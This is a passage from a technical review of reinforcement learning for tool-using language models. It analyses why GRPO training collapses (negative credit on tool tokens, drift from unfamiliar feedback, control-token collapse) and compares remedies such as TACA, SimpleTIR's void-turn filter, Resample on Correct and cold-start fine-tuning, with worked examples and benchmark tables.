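The training method was a turn-level version of GRPO, which counts a trajectory's reward once for each of its turns when it computes the mean and standard deviation. A five-turn failure therefore counts five times. Let $u_i$ be the number of tool tokens in trajectory $i$, $M$ the number of turns in the group and $N$ the number of tokens the model wrote. With rewards of 0 and 1, the total credit that the tool tokens receive is

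$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_i\hat{A}_i = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\,(\bar{u}^{+} - \bar{u}^{-})$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $\bar{u}^{+}$ and $\bar{u}^{-}$ are the average numbers of tool tokens per turn in correct and wrong trajectories. The total is negative exactly when wrong trajectories have more tool tokens per turn.

Suppose three correct trajectories have 2 turns and 40 tool tokens each, and one wrong trajectory has 5 turns and 200 tool tokens. Six of the eleven turns belong to correct trajectories, so the mean reward is 0.545 and the standard deviation is 0.498. Each correct trajectory has an advantage of 0.913 and the wrong one has −1.095. The tool tokens' total credit, before division by $N$, is

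$$3 \times 40 \times 0.913 \;-\; 200 \times 1.095 \;\approx\; 110 - 219 \;\approx\; -110$$

Three of the four trajectories were correct, yet the tool calls lose credit overall. The formula gives the same result because the wrong trajectory has 40 tool tokens per turn, while the correct ones have 20.

With ordinary GRPO advantages, the total is even lower, at about −277, and its sign depends on the number of tool tokens per trajectory instead of per turn. If the wrong trajectory had only 80 tool tokens, or 16 per turn, the total would be +22 under turn-level GRPO but −69 under ordinary GRPO. According to the study, the released code for *Search-R1* and *SimpleTIR* computes advantages in the ordinary way and averages the loss over all tokens. Long failed trajectories should therefore make the total negative more easily with that code than in the study's own runs.

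### The extra weight of long failures

Averaging over all tokens gives long trajectories more influence. In the example, suppose each correct trajectory has 200 tokens in total and the wrong one has 2,000. The wrong trajectory then has 77% of the weight in the update, instead of the 25% it would have if all four counted equally. Weighting by length changes the tool tokens' average credit from about +0.11 under equal weights to −0.04.

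In the 3-billion-parameter run, weighting by length turned the total tool credit from positive to negative in 73.6% of the 500 training batches. The credit was negative in 80.8% of batches with length weighting, but would have been negative in only 8.2% with equal weights. In nearly all the batches with negative credit, the sign therefore depended on how the software averaged the loss.

An obvious fix would be to give trajectories equal weight, as the formula in Xue and colleagues' paper does. The study instead keeps the length weighting and changes the advantages. It also tested Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division by the standard deviation and replaces the response length with a constant. This raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average only from 28.6% to 29.0%, but dividing by a constant still gives long trajectories more weight, so the result doesn't show whether equal weighting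 would work.

Failed code makes wrong trajectories longer. At step 500, the model called the tool again in the next turn after 89.4% of failed first calls, compared with 11.9% of successful ones. It wrote a median of 2,048 further tokens after a failure and 107 after a success. Most of the study's other experiments limited a single turn to 2,048 tokens, so many retries may have run until the software cut them off.

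A user would usually want the model to retry after a `NameError`. But if the final answer is wrong, every token of the retry gets the same negative advantage, even if the repaired script ran without errors. In all four models tested on mathematics, wrong trajectories had higher retry rates than correct ones. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the rates were 60.6% for wrong trajectories and 36.0% for correct ones.

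Negative total credit doesn't guarantee that the model will call the tool less. The total adds up the coefficients on the tokens' gradients, but those gradients point in different directions. In this run, the share of trajectories using the tool rose slightly, and the credit problem may have reduced the quality of the code instead. The direction of causation is also uncertain. Wrong trajectories had on average 24 more tool tokens per turn than correct ones in the first 200 steps, when accuracy was generally improving, and 122 more afterwards. Worse code would lead to more retries, so the imbalance could be partly a result of the decline.

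A smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did abandon the tool under ReTool, another training method in the comparison, using Python in only 1.5% of trajectories during the first 100 steps. Its training accuracy was 49.2%, slightly above the 48.1% of a run that used the tool in three-quarters of trajectories. A policy can therefore stop using a tool without losing much reward on its training problems.

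### Three changes to the credit

The study's remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), has three parts. One of them, Advantage Projection, computes the mean advantage of all tool tokens in a group and, if it is negative, raises every tool token's advantage by the same amount to bring the mean to zero. In the example the mean is $-110/320 \approx -0.34$, so adding 0.34 raises the advantage of tool tokens from 0.91 to 1.26 in the correct trajectories and from −1.10 to −0.75 in the wrong one. The wrong trajectory's tool tokens still have a lower advantage than the others, but tool tokens no longer lose credit on average.

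Decision Contrast rewards the choice between using the tool and answering directly. It compares the mean reward $\bar{R}_{\text{tool}}$ of trajectories that used the tool with the mean reward $\bar{R}_{\text{direct}}$ of those that didn't:

$$U = \frac{n}{n+\eta}\,(\bar{R}_{\text{tool}} - \bar{R}_{\text{direct}})$$

Here $n$ is the size of the smaller set, and $\eta$ shrinks comparisons based on few attempts. If four of five attempts with the tool succeed and one of three without it does, the difference is 0.47. With an illustrative $\eta = 1$, $U$ is 0.35. The trainer multiplies $U$ by a fixed weight, then adds the result to the advantage of the marker that opens a tool call and subtracts it from the advantage of the marker that opens a direct answer. When direct answers do better, $U$ is negative, so the correction discourages tool use.

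Supervised Replay stores tool calls from trajectories with correct answers, together with their contexts. At each update, the model also trains to reproduce a sample of these calls by next-token prediction, so it keeps learning from working code even if recent attempts contain little of it.

The table shows average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model (instruction-tuned) | Turn-level GRPO | TACA | Gain in points |
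|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.63 | 33.24 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.90 | 43.51 | 3.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.59 | 45.97 | 3.38 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.61 | 15.17 | 1.56 |

Success in WebShop also rose from 56.8% to 67.2% with the smallest Qwen model. On that model, the mathematics average fell by 2.97 points without Advantage Projection, 2.66 without Decision Contrast and 3.03 without Supervised Replay. The drop without Advantage Projection is the most direct support for the negative-credit account. Supervised Replay helped about as much, but practising successful calls could help regardless of what caused the decline. The study leaves variation between training seeds to further work, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

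### PPO and GRPO on the same kind of feedback

Deng and colleagues object to the drift hypothesis because PPO stays comparatively stable with the same kind of tool feedback as GRPO. If unfamiliar feedback were enough to cause collapse, PPO should collapse too. They make the same objection to the training-inference mismatch as an explanation.

The original comparison of PPO and GRPO comes from the *Search-R1* runs mentioned earlier. Jin and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models with both algorithms and the same search engine. GRPO learned faster but collapsed, while PPO remained stable. As the table above shows, GRPO's best checkpoints still scored slightly higher for three of the four models, though PPO scored much higher for the 7-billion-parameter base model.

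In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in WebShop and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to target squares. The table gives average rewards, which use a different scale for each task.

| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-level PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without thinking | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
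| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with thinking | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Neither dropping the division by the standard deviation nor removing the penalty for moving away from the reference model helped GRPO in WebShop. Putting more distinct questions in each batch helped, but only delayed the crash. The paper attributes the crash to assigning the same advantage to every turn and to the high variance of estimates based on a few sampled attempts. With PPO, small changes to the two learning rates could also make training fail.

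PPO's second model, the critic, predicts the final reward from the context so far. Suppose it predicts 0.5 before a search and 0.9 after good results come back, but the language model then answers incorrectly and receives a reward of 0. In the token-level version that Li and colleagues used, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. The search therefore gets an advantage of about −0.5, and the answer gets about −0.9. If half the answers in the group were correct, GRPO would give both the search and the incorrect answer an advantage of −1.

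PPO therefore still penalises a good search in a failed trajectory, but less than it penalises the bad answer. This complicates both the credit-assignment account and the drift hypothesis. PPO's stability may come partly from better credit assignment and partly from steadier estimates, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

Drift may still contribute to collapse even though PPO is stable. Suppose unfamiliar feedback leads the model to write gibberish. A good critic would soon predict a reward near zero, say 0.02, so the later gibberish would get an advantage of only −0.02. Under GRPO, those tokens would carry the trajectory's full penalty, and the gradient formula multiplies that penalty by an importance ratio with no upper limit. Unfamiliar feedback could therefore lead the model to produce improbable tokens, which GRPO would turn into harmful updates. The PPO results suggest only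 that unfamiliar feedback does not cause collapse by itself. The feedback in those experiments also consisted of search results, shop pages and puzzle boards, which may be less disruptive than tracebacks.

### Separating drift from misplaced credit

These accounts can all apply to the same run. A strange traceback may lead to a confused retry, which makes the failed trajectory longer and adds many improbable tokens. Length weighting then increases that trajectory's share of the update, and its penalties spread to similar correct responses. Other faults may add to this. For example, *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the disruption of structured tool calls to over-amplified control tokens.

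If drift is the cause, the damage should first appear in the turns after unfamiliar feedback, whereas displacement can begin in a first turn that right and wrong attempts share. Deng and colleagues' search runs fit displacement better, since the first turn lost likelihood faster and could become nonsense. The negative-credit account fits the interpreter runs, where failed responses grew longer and code got worse. It fits the search runs less well because response length barely changed. However, an average over all responses could hide a growing difference in length between right and wrong ones.

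Remedies give only indirect evidence. Xue and colleagues based their filter for void turns on the drift hypothesis. In the TACA comparison, the filter scored 1.2 points below turn-level GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.2 points below it on the 3-billion-parameter model. But those runs started from instruction-tuned models, which may produce fewer void turns than the base models they designed the filter for.

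A better test would vary the feedback and the credit assignment independently. An experimenter could train the same base model with a code interpreter under all four combinations of feedback (raw output or the plain-language paraphrase suggested earlier) and credit assignment (one advantage per trajectory or a separate estimate for each turn). The table shows what each account predicts if its cause is the only one.

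| | Raw output | Paraphrased output |
|---|---|---|
| One advantage per trajectory | Both accounts predict collapse | Drift predicts stability, misplaced credit predicts collapse |
| Separate advantage per turn | Drift predicts collapse, misplaced credit predicts stability | Both accounts predict stability |

If either change alone prevented collapse, the two causes would probably depend on each other, as when a traceback leads to a retry and the retry leads to an oversized penalty. Each experimental condition would need several random seeds, because the timing of collapse can vary between runs.

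Deng and colleagues' single-update test could help show, with less compute, which penalties do more damage. Starting from one saved policy and one batch, an experimenter could remove the penalties on first turns, apply an update and measure the likelihood of the correct responses. They could then restore the policy and repeat the update, this time removing only the penalties on turns that follow an error message. The penalties whose removal better preserved that likelihood would be the more damaging ones.

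## Removing derailed trajectories from training

If a few derailed attempts do most of the damage in an update, a trainer can simply leave them out. Xue and colleagues built the SimpleTIR method around this idea. It adds one check to ordinary GRPO training, a search for void turns, which contain neither a complete code block nor a final answer:

1. Sample a group of trajectories for each question, running the model's code after each turn.
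2. Score each final answer.
3. Inspect every turn of every trajectory.
4. If any turn is void, mask the loss of the whole trajectory, including its good turns.
5. Update the policy on the remaining trajectories.

The check takes almost no compute and has no threshold to tune, but it changes the balance of the update. Suppose one of four attempts is right, and two of the three wrong ones contain a void turn. The advantages are 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure, and the filter removes two of the three penalties. If the trainer instead recomputed the advantages from the two remaining attempts, they would be 1 and −1. The description of the method doesn't specify whether the advantages are computed before or after filtering.

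Dropping only the void turn would leave the penalty on the turns before it, even if their code was flawless. It would also keep any later turns, which the model wrote after reading its own broken text. Masking everything from the void turn onwards would remove the later turns but still penalize the earlier ones, so Xue and colleagues drop the whole trajectory. As a result, real mistakes in early turns also go unpenalized. In the inscribed-circle problem described earlier, the model's geometry was wrong from the first turn, and the filter would discard that mistake along with the gibberish.

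Another way to protect good early turns is to score each turn separately. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) does this with rewards based on the tool's feedback and the format of the call.

### Results on Qwen2.5-7B

Xue and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on two collections of mathematics problems, with no demonstrations beforehand. The model could at first run code up to five times per response, in responses of up to about 16,000 tokens. When the average response stopped growing, they raised the limits to ten runs and about 24,000 tokens. The table shows the best score, in percent, that each version reached within 1,000 gradient steps, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

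| Training method | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Void-turn filter (SimpleTIR) | 50.5 | 88.4 |
| No filter | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Filter for improbable tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Filter for high importance ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| Stop at void turns, but keep the trajectory in the loss | 26.1 | 77.3 |

The gap of almost 30 points on AIME 2024 is far too large to be sampling noise, and the gradient norm stayed much steadier with the filter. The table gives each run's best checkpoint, so the unstable runs probably ended with lower scores than it shows.

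The last row is the most informative. Stopping at a void turn keeps any later gibberish out of the update, but the score was still only 26.1%. Xue and colleagues blame credit assignment, since an attempt that stops at a void turn can hardly earn a reward and its early turns still take the penalty. That is plausible, but the void turn and any improbable tokens in it also stay in the loss, which could explain the low score too. Masking the void turn while still penalising the turns before it would separate the two explanations.

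The filters for improbable tokens and high ratios are harder to interpret. Xue and colleagues say that the filters' thresholds are difficult to tune and that the filters leave the credit problem unsolved, but the paper describes them as masking tokens in one place and as filtering trajectories in another. Dropping whole trajectories would remove some of the penalties on other tokens, which masking a few tokens would leave in place.

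A useful control would drop the same number of failed trajectories at random. Trajectories with void turns nearly always fail, so the filter removes strange text but also reduces the total penalty in each update. That reduction could help by itself, since penalties on failed attempts can damage correct behaviour in the ways the previous section described. If random removal worked nearly as well, the filter's benefit would come mostly from weaker penalties, and the result would be little evidence about drift.

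The scores are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025, 50.5% was a strong result for a 7-billion-parameter model trained without demonstrations. ZeroTIR-7B, an earlier model of that kind, had reached 39.6%. But *rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had already reported 80.6% with a 14-billion-parameter model. When Xue and colleagues published the SimpleTIR paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, they added a result of 48.1% for the newer Qwen3-4B-Base.

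The filter is not helpful everywhere, as its slightly negative effect on the two small instruction-tuned models in the TACA comparison showed.

### Comparison with a cold-started model

With the 32-billion-parameter base model, Xue and colleagues reached 59.9% on AIME 2024 and 49.2% on AIME 2025. ReTool-32B, which had a cold start, scored 67.0% and 49.3%. The two models also had different starting points and training data, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the cold start.

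Xue and colleagues concede that a cold start significantly improves performance, but argue that training without one preserves more varied reasoning. To support this, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label the patterns in responses that reached the right answer.

| Pattern | ReTool-32B | SimpleTIR-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive reasoning (separate scripts for separate sub-questions) | 18.9% | 46.5% |
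| Cross-verification (checking a result with code or text) | 82.4% | 86.0% |
| Error correction (writing new code after a bug) | 25.8% | 38.0% |

These counts show that the SimpleTIR model splits problems into several scripts more often. They are weaker evidence of greater diversity, because a model could use all three patterns in nearly the same way every time. The error-correction figure is also ambiguous, since a model that writes more bugs has more to correct. Because the counts cover only correct responses, the two columns may describe different mixtures of problems.

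The error-correction figure shows that a model can still learn to fix code when the filter is used. A script that crashes is still a complete code block, so the turn containing it is not void.

### Restricting tool calls instead of dropping attempts

Bai and colleagues stabilised training without discarding any trajectories. Their recipe has three main parts:

- The software runs code only when it finds both the opening and closing markers of a code block.
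- The loss excludes tool feedback.
- The limit on tool calls rises from two to three and then to four during training.

They illustrate the third part with a question about how many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both. A model with too few calls runs one script, has to count the numbers divisible by both without code, gets 65 instead of 66 and answers 401. A model with too many calls keeps writing scripts, ends by counting the multiples of 75 and answers 13. With a suitable number of calls, the model runs two scripts, subtracts 66 from 466 and gets the correct answer, 400.

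The table shows what happened when they changed one part at a time, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. OlymMATH is a set of olympiad-level problems.

| Version | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | OlymMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 86.4 | 42.3 | 31.6 |
| Always two calls | 83.1 | 38.8 | 29.4 |
| Always four calls | 84.8 | 40.7 | 30.6 |
| No exact code boundaries | 84.1 | 40.2 | 30.4 |
| No feedback masking | 84.0 | 39.7 | 30.0 |

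Every change lowered all three scores, but only by 1 to 3.5 points. The AIME score comes from 480 attempts, so chance alone could shift it by a point or two. The consistent drops across the three sets are better evidence than any single drop.

None of these changes did nearly as much harm as removing the void-turn filter in the SimpleTIR experiments. The starting model is a likely reason. Bai and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-Math had already trained on a lot of code. It used code in over 85% of responses from early in training. A general base model probably derails more often, so a filter would probably help it more. A limit of two to four calls also gives the model fewer chances to derail than a limit of five to ten.

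Bai and colleagues say that gradually raising the limit keeps the policy from settling too early on a narrow set of behaviours. Under the drift hypothesis, short trajectories protect the model until it has learned to read the tool's output. Final accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

It is unclear whether Bai and colleagues used an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy random. In the first version of the paper, they wrote that they disabled it because more randomness amplifies the noise from tool feedback, but in the version published at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, they wrote that they enabled it.

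### Filtering successes instead of failures

Shang and colleagues select trajectories in almost the opposite way. They found that GRPO reinforces failed tool calls in trajectories that reach a right answer, because those calls share the positive advantage. Under plain GRPO, the tool-call error rate in correct trajectories fell at first, then levelled off at about 15% for Qwen2.5-32B and 10% for Qwen3-14B.

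Their method, called Resample on Correct, samples 32 trajectories per question and trains on 16. It keeps a random half of the failures without filtering them. It also keeps half of the successes, but favours those with a low penalty score:

$$p = \frac{\text{failed tool calls}}{\text{all tool calls}} + \min\Big(1,\ \frac{a-1}{K}\Big)$$

Here $a$ is the number of answer blocks and $K$ is the number of turns. The first term is 0.5 if the model never called the tool, and the second is 1 if there is no answer block. The chance of selecting a successful trajectory is inversely proportional to $p$.

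If 12 of the 32 attempts are right, the trainer keeps 6 successes and 10 failures. A success with one failed call out of four and a single answer block has $p = 0.25$, while a success that never used the tool has $p = 0.5$, so the first is twice as likely to be selected. The success rate is the same among the 16 kept attempts as among all 32, so successes still get an advantage of about 1.29 and failures about −0.77. Unlike the void-turn filter, which weakens the total penalty, this method keeps the balance between credit and penalty and changes only which successes receive the credit.

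In a 300-step comparison with plain GRPO, Resample on Correct had higher accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 throughout training, and its responses were shorter. Tool errors in its successful trajectories also kept falling. Resample on Correct generated 32 trajectories per question, while plain GRPO generated 16. The extra sampling alone can't explain much of the improvement, because picking 16 of the 32 at random would be little different from generating only 16.

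Shang and colleagues decided against penalising tool errors in the reward because they worried that the model would learn to exploit the penalty, or would explore less while it was still bad at using the tool. They also tried selecting successful but repetitive trajectories less often, and this lowered scores. Some of the apparent repetition was useful, such as two similar tool calls with different inputs to check a result.

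Their version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.4% on AIME 2024 and 57.3% on AIME 2025 after only the first two of three planned stages of reinforcement learning. Both scores are higher than those of ReTool-32B and SimpleTIR-32B, but the training data and starting models differed, so this is not a controlled test of the selection rules.

The results show that a multi-turn run can do well while training on its worst failures. Shang and colleagues began with instruction-tuned models, or first taught the base model basic tool use and formatting, which may have kept those failures from becoming too unusual. But when they continued training the 14-billion-parameter model past step 510, both the policy and the reward collapsed. Raising the sampling temperature, allowing longer responses or more tool calls, loosening the clipping and resetting the optimiser did not help. They suspect that the model had reached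 the limit of its capacity. They do not list a correction for training-inference mismatch among the attempted fixes, so the mismatch remains another possible cause.

A trainer can add good trajectories instead of removing bad ones. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) resamples from the point of the tool call to find more correct trajectories that use the tool.

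### Lessons lost with the discarded trajectories

Any filter may remove examples from which the model could learn to recover. Bai and colleagues examined 960 responses that their trained model gave to AIME problems. Of the 345 correct responses, 39.4% contained code that failed to run, which is their main evidence that error messages can be useful.

In the same data, responses containing failed code were right about 26% of the time, compared with about 49% for responses in which all the code ran. Hard problems probably cause both failed code and wrong answers, so the gap doesn't measure how much the failures themselves reduce accuracy.

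Successful repairs were also rare. All the code ran in 60.6% of correct responses, and the final script ran in 65.5%. The remaining 4.9% had an earlier failure followed by a final script that worked, which is about one in eight of the correct responses containing failed code. In the rest of those, the model answered correctly even though its last script failed.

The two selection rules treat recoveries differently. The void-turn filter keeps repairs after a traceback, because crashed code doesn't make a turn void. It removes only recoveries from void turns, which should be scarce if void turns are as rare in successful trajectories as Xue and colleagues say. Resample on Correct is less likely to select repaired successes but still includes some. Training methods that deliberately use failures, discussed later, try to make more use of such examples.

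A more serious problem is that a policy gets no direct penalty for behaviour that the filter removes. Suppose a policy has a long and a short way of solving a problem and tries each 100 times. The long way gives 40 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 50 attempts that are cut off at the length limit. The short way gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. The short way is better, at 60% to 40%, if truncated attempts count as failures, but the long way appears better, at 80% to 60%, if the trainer drops them. Training then favours long responses, so more attempts hit the limit.

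When Shang and colleagues discarded truncated responses, as some earlier methods do, the share of over-long responses increased. Many of these responses were repetitive, and Shang and colleagues suggest that the model kept producing them because it received no negative feedback. When they penalised truncated responses instead, the model quickly corrected itself after each surge in length. They present this as a lesson from their own runs and don't claim that such filtering always fails.

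In *AgentOmnia* (2026), Huawei Cloud's post-training team likewise warns that masking truncated attempts may bias a policy towards longer responses. The team discards attempts spoiled by an outside fault, such as a failed API call or a crashed environment, because the policy was not responsible. An attempt that reaches the length limit is discarded only if it passes basic validity checks, such as a check for repeated tool calls. If it fails them, it gets a negative reward.

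This is a sensible compromise, since a sound solution that runs out of space is different from an attempt that repeats the same call until it reaches the limit. The team had noticed that failed attempts often repeated calls when the model should have asked the user for missing information. The paper gives no results for the filtering rule alone. The finished model's average score across four benchmarks rose from 22.9% to 41.7%, but that gain reflects the whole training pipeline.

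The table shows what the three rules would do with the same four attempts.

| Attempt | Xue and colleagues | Shang and colleagues | *AgentOmnia* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer after one traceback | Rewarded | Rewarded if selected, but less likely to be selected than a clean success | Rewarded |
| Wrong answer, every turn complete | Penalised | Penalised if in the random half | Penalised |
| Wrong answer after a void turn | Dropped | Penalised if in the random half | Penalised |
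| Cut off by the length limit in the middle of a script | Dropped | Penalised if in the random half | Dropped if it passes the checks, otherwise penalised |

The last row shows why the objection about length also applies to SimpleTIR. A turn that the limit cuts off partway through its only script is void, so the filter removes it without a penalty. Xue and colleagues report that average response length rose smoothly during training, along with the scores. Length may have grown because longer responses helped the model solve harder problems, but this bias could also have contributed. Tracking the share of attempts that the filter drops would help to show whether it did, because the bias should make that share grow.

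### Void turns outside mathematics

A void turn is only a rough sign that an attempt has derailed. The filter discards a good attempt when the void turn contains sound reasoning, and it can miss real breakdowns. For example, a version adapted to search would keep the attempt containing the nonsense about *Green Eggs and Ham* from the previous section, because a valid search query followed it in the same turn.

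The definition also depends on how the software handles a turn without a tool call. In the system that Shang and colleagues used, such a turn ends the attempt, so a void turn could only be the last one, and the filter would only remove attempts with no final answer. For an agent that talks to customers, asking for an order number would count as a void turn because it involves neither code nor a final answer, yet it may be the right thing to do. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that void turns may not be a suitable indicator for tasks other than multi-turn tool-integrated reasoning.

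## Using demonstrations and teacher models to stabilise training

A filter can only select from attempts the model generates itself. Suppose a base model reaches a correct answer 2% of the time after receiving a traceback. A group of sixteen attempts then has only a 28% chance of containing a success, and a group without one produces no update. If the success rate were 30%, almost every group would contain a success.

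A cold start aims to raise that rate before reinforcement learning begins. The trainer takes example trajectories, complete with tool feedback and sensible replies to it, and minimises

$$-\sum_t m_t \ln \pi_\theta(o_t \mid o_{<t})$$

where $m_t$ is the feedback mask. In the two-turn example from the first section, this raises the probability of the sentence stating the sum, given the question, the script and the output 104. If the examples include tracebacks, the model also practises responding to those.

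### ReTool's rewritten solutions

In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) made their training examples from solutions written without any tool. They used an automatic prompt to replace hand calculations with code and the interpreter's output, and discarded examples with formatting faults or wrong final answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the rest, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using PPO and a reward based on the final answer.

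The cold start raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 40.9%, and 400 steps of reinforcement learning raised it to 67.0%. A text-only version, with its own cold start and more than 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, reached 40.0%. The cold start evidently helped the model begin using the interpreter. Its effect on training stability is less clear, because Feng and colleagues report no run that used the interpreter without the cold start. PPO and the instruction-tuned starting model may also have helped keep training stable.

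The trained model could repair its own code. In one response, it called a function, `greedy`, that it had not defined, received a `NameError`, wrote that the functions must share a scope, and produced a script that ran. Feng and colleagues describe this as emergent because their data contained no explicit examples of self-correction. But the starting model had probably read many debugging discussions in pretraining, so reinforcement learning may have brought out an existing skill.

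### Stitched and real trajectories

Examples like these are often called stitched, because code and output replace part of an existing solution. If the original solution says "17 × 23 = 391, so the area is 391", the stitched version has a script, the output 391 and the same conclusion. The output always provides the value used in the next sentence, so the model gets little practice with blank outputs or error messages.

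*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) compares ReTool's stitched data with 3,000 real trajectories, in which a 30-billion-parameter coding model solved problems with a live interpreter. The table shows average accuracy (%) over 32 attempts per problem, with the interpreter available and before any reinforcement learning.

| Model and test | No cold start | Stitched data | Real data |
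|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 17.9 | 4.4 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 16.3 | 3.7 | 29.8 |

The stitched data barely helped the 7-billion-parameter model and made the 4-billion-parameter one much worse. This is surprising, since similar data had helped ReTool's 32-billion-parameter model. The smaller models may be easier to disrupt, and their fine-tuning was also heavier, with five passes through the data instead of two and a learning rate 50 times as high.

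According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, real trajectories contain four things that stitching can't reproduce: analysis before a call, checks during execution, recovery after failed attempts, and reflection on whether to use the tool. Recovery matters most for unfamiliar feedback, because it shows the model what to write after an error. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of recovery, because the real data also covered programming problems and a reward model had selected the best trajectories for two-thirds of the set. Replacing only the trajectories that contain failed calls with clean ones would show how much the recoveries contribute.

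A cold start can also keep a model using its tool. When the same researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a version that writes long reasoning before answering, its average number of tool calls fell to about zero. When they first gave it a cold start on the real trajectories, it kept using the interpreter, but it ended up only about as accurate as the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

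Some problems remain after a cold start. The 7-billion-parameter model still did not improve when trained on the full set of 30,000 problems, and began to improve only when the researchers matched the problems' difficulty to its ability. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains research agents from a cold start, reports that a sizeable share of their trajectories are still void. Its trainer includes these trajectories when computing advantages but leaves them out of the loss.

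### Collapse in the markers around a tool call

*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* examines a breakdown that starts with the special control tokens models use to mark the start and end of a tool call and the end of a turn. Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B on 300 tasks from BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model calls functions over several turns to carry out requests such as booking a flight. The reward was 1 only if the model both left the simulated system in the correct state and made the required calls.

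They sorted the models' outputs into four states.

| State | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Healthy tool call | A valid call between matching opening and closing markers |
| Healthy response | Ordinary text with no tool markers and a proper ending |
| Polluted text | Text or a call with missing, extra or misplaced markers |
| Collapsed | Almost nothing but markers, such as one that opens a call followed immediately by one that ends the turn |

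Early in training, the Qwen2.5 model kept tool calls separate from ordinary text. Fragments of tool markers then appeared in the text, and eventually most of the output collapsed. Hao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had made the control tokens far too probable. One plausible reason is that every call contains the same markers, so each rewarded trajectory reinforces them many times, while it may reinforce a particular function name only once. The counts show the order of events but can't confirm this explanation.

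A collapsed output would count as a void turn under Xue and colleagues' definition. But outputs can collapse without unfamiliar feedback, and the experiments did not vary the feedback.

The collapsed Qwen2.5 model could still choose functions and fill in their arguments, as long as it didn't have to use the damaged markers of its usual call format. Hao and colleagues tested it on ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark, in two call formats. It scored 0% in Qwen's usual format, which was the one used in training, and 24.8% in ACEBench's own format, close to the untrained model's 26.0%.

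This evidence covers only simple tasks. Every version of the model, including the untrained one, scored zero on the multi-turn part of ACEBench in the benchmark's own format, so the test can't show whether a model can still carry out longer plans after a collapse.

### Five ways to add supervision

Hao and colleagues compared five ways to combine reinforcement learning with supervision:

- Fine-tuning first: an ordinary cold start, followed by GRPO.
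- Off-policy supervision: one of the eight trajectories in each group is the reference solution.
- Hints: two of the eight attempts begin with a hint, which the trainer removes before the update.
- Erroneous trajectory supervision: training alternates between GRPO and fine-tuning on reference solutions to questions that every attempt got wrong.
- Process reflection supervision: as in the previous method, but the model also learns to write another model's comments on its attempts.

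The table shows average scores in percent at the end of training. The last two columns test the Qwen2.5 model on ACEBench's unfamiliar tools.

| Training | Qwen2.5, BFCL | Qwen3, BFCL | Qwen2.5, new tools, usual format | Qwen2.5, new tools, new format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| GRPO alone | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 16.8 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
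| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 17.3 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Off-policy supervision | 1.5 | 0.0 | 23.2 | 25.8 |
| Hints | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 22.5 |
| Erroneous trajectories | 20.0 | 23.3 | 21.6 | 8.8 |
| Process reflection | 25.8 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

Alternating between fine-tuning and GRPO worked best for both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. With a cold start alone, the Qwen2.5 run stayed stable, but the Qwen3 run improved at first and then collapsed to zero.

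Hao and colleagues blame the Qwen3 collapse on inconsistent formatting. To switch off the model's thinking mode, they inserted an empty thinking block before each action during reinforcement learning, but their fine-tuning examples had no such block. They also removed the block before each update, so the update used a different context from the one in which the model had written its text. The hints have the same problem. This kind of context mismatch, which RTPO avoids, may partly explain the low scores for hints and for the Qwen3 cold start.

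The last two columns show the drawback of supervision. Fine-tuning alone has the opposite effect to GRPO alone. The fine-tuned model works in the usual format but scores zero in a new one, because it has learned to make calls in only one format. The two alternating methods reduce this loss but do not remove it. None of the trained versions matched the untrained model on new tools, whichever format they used.

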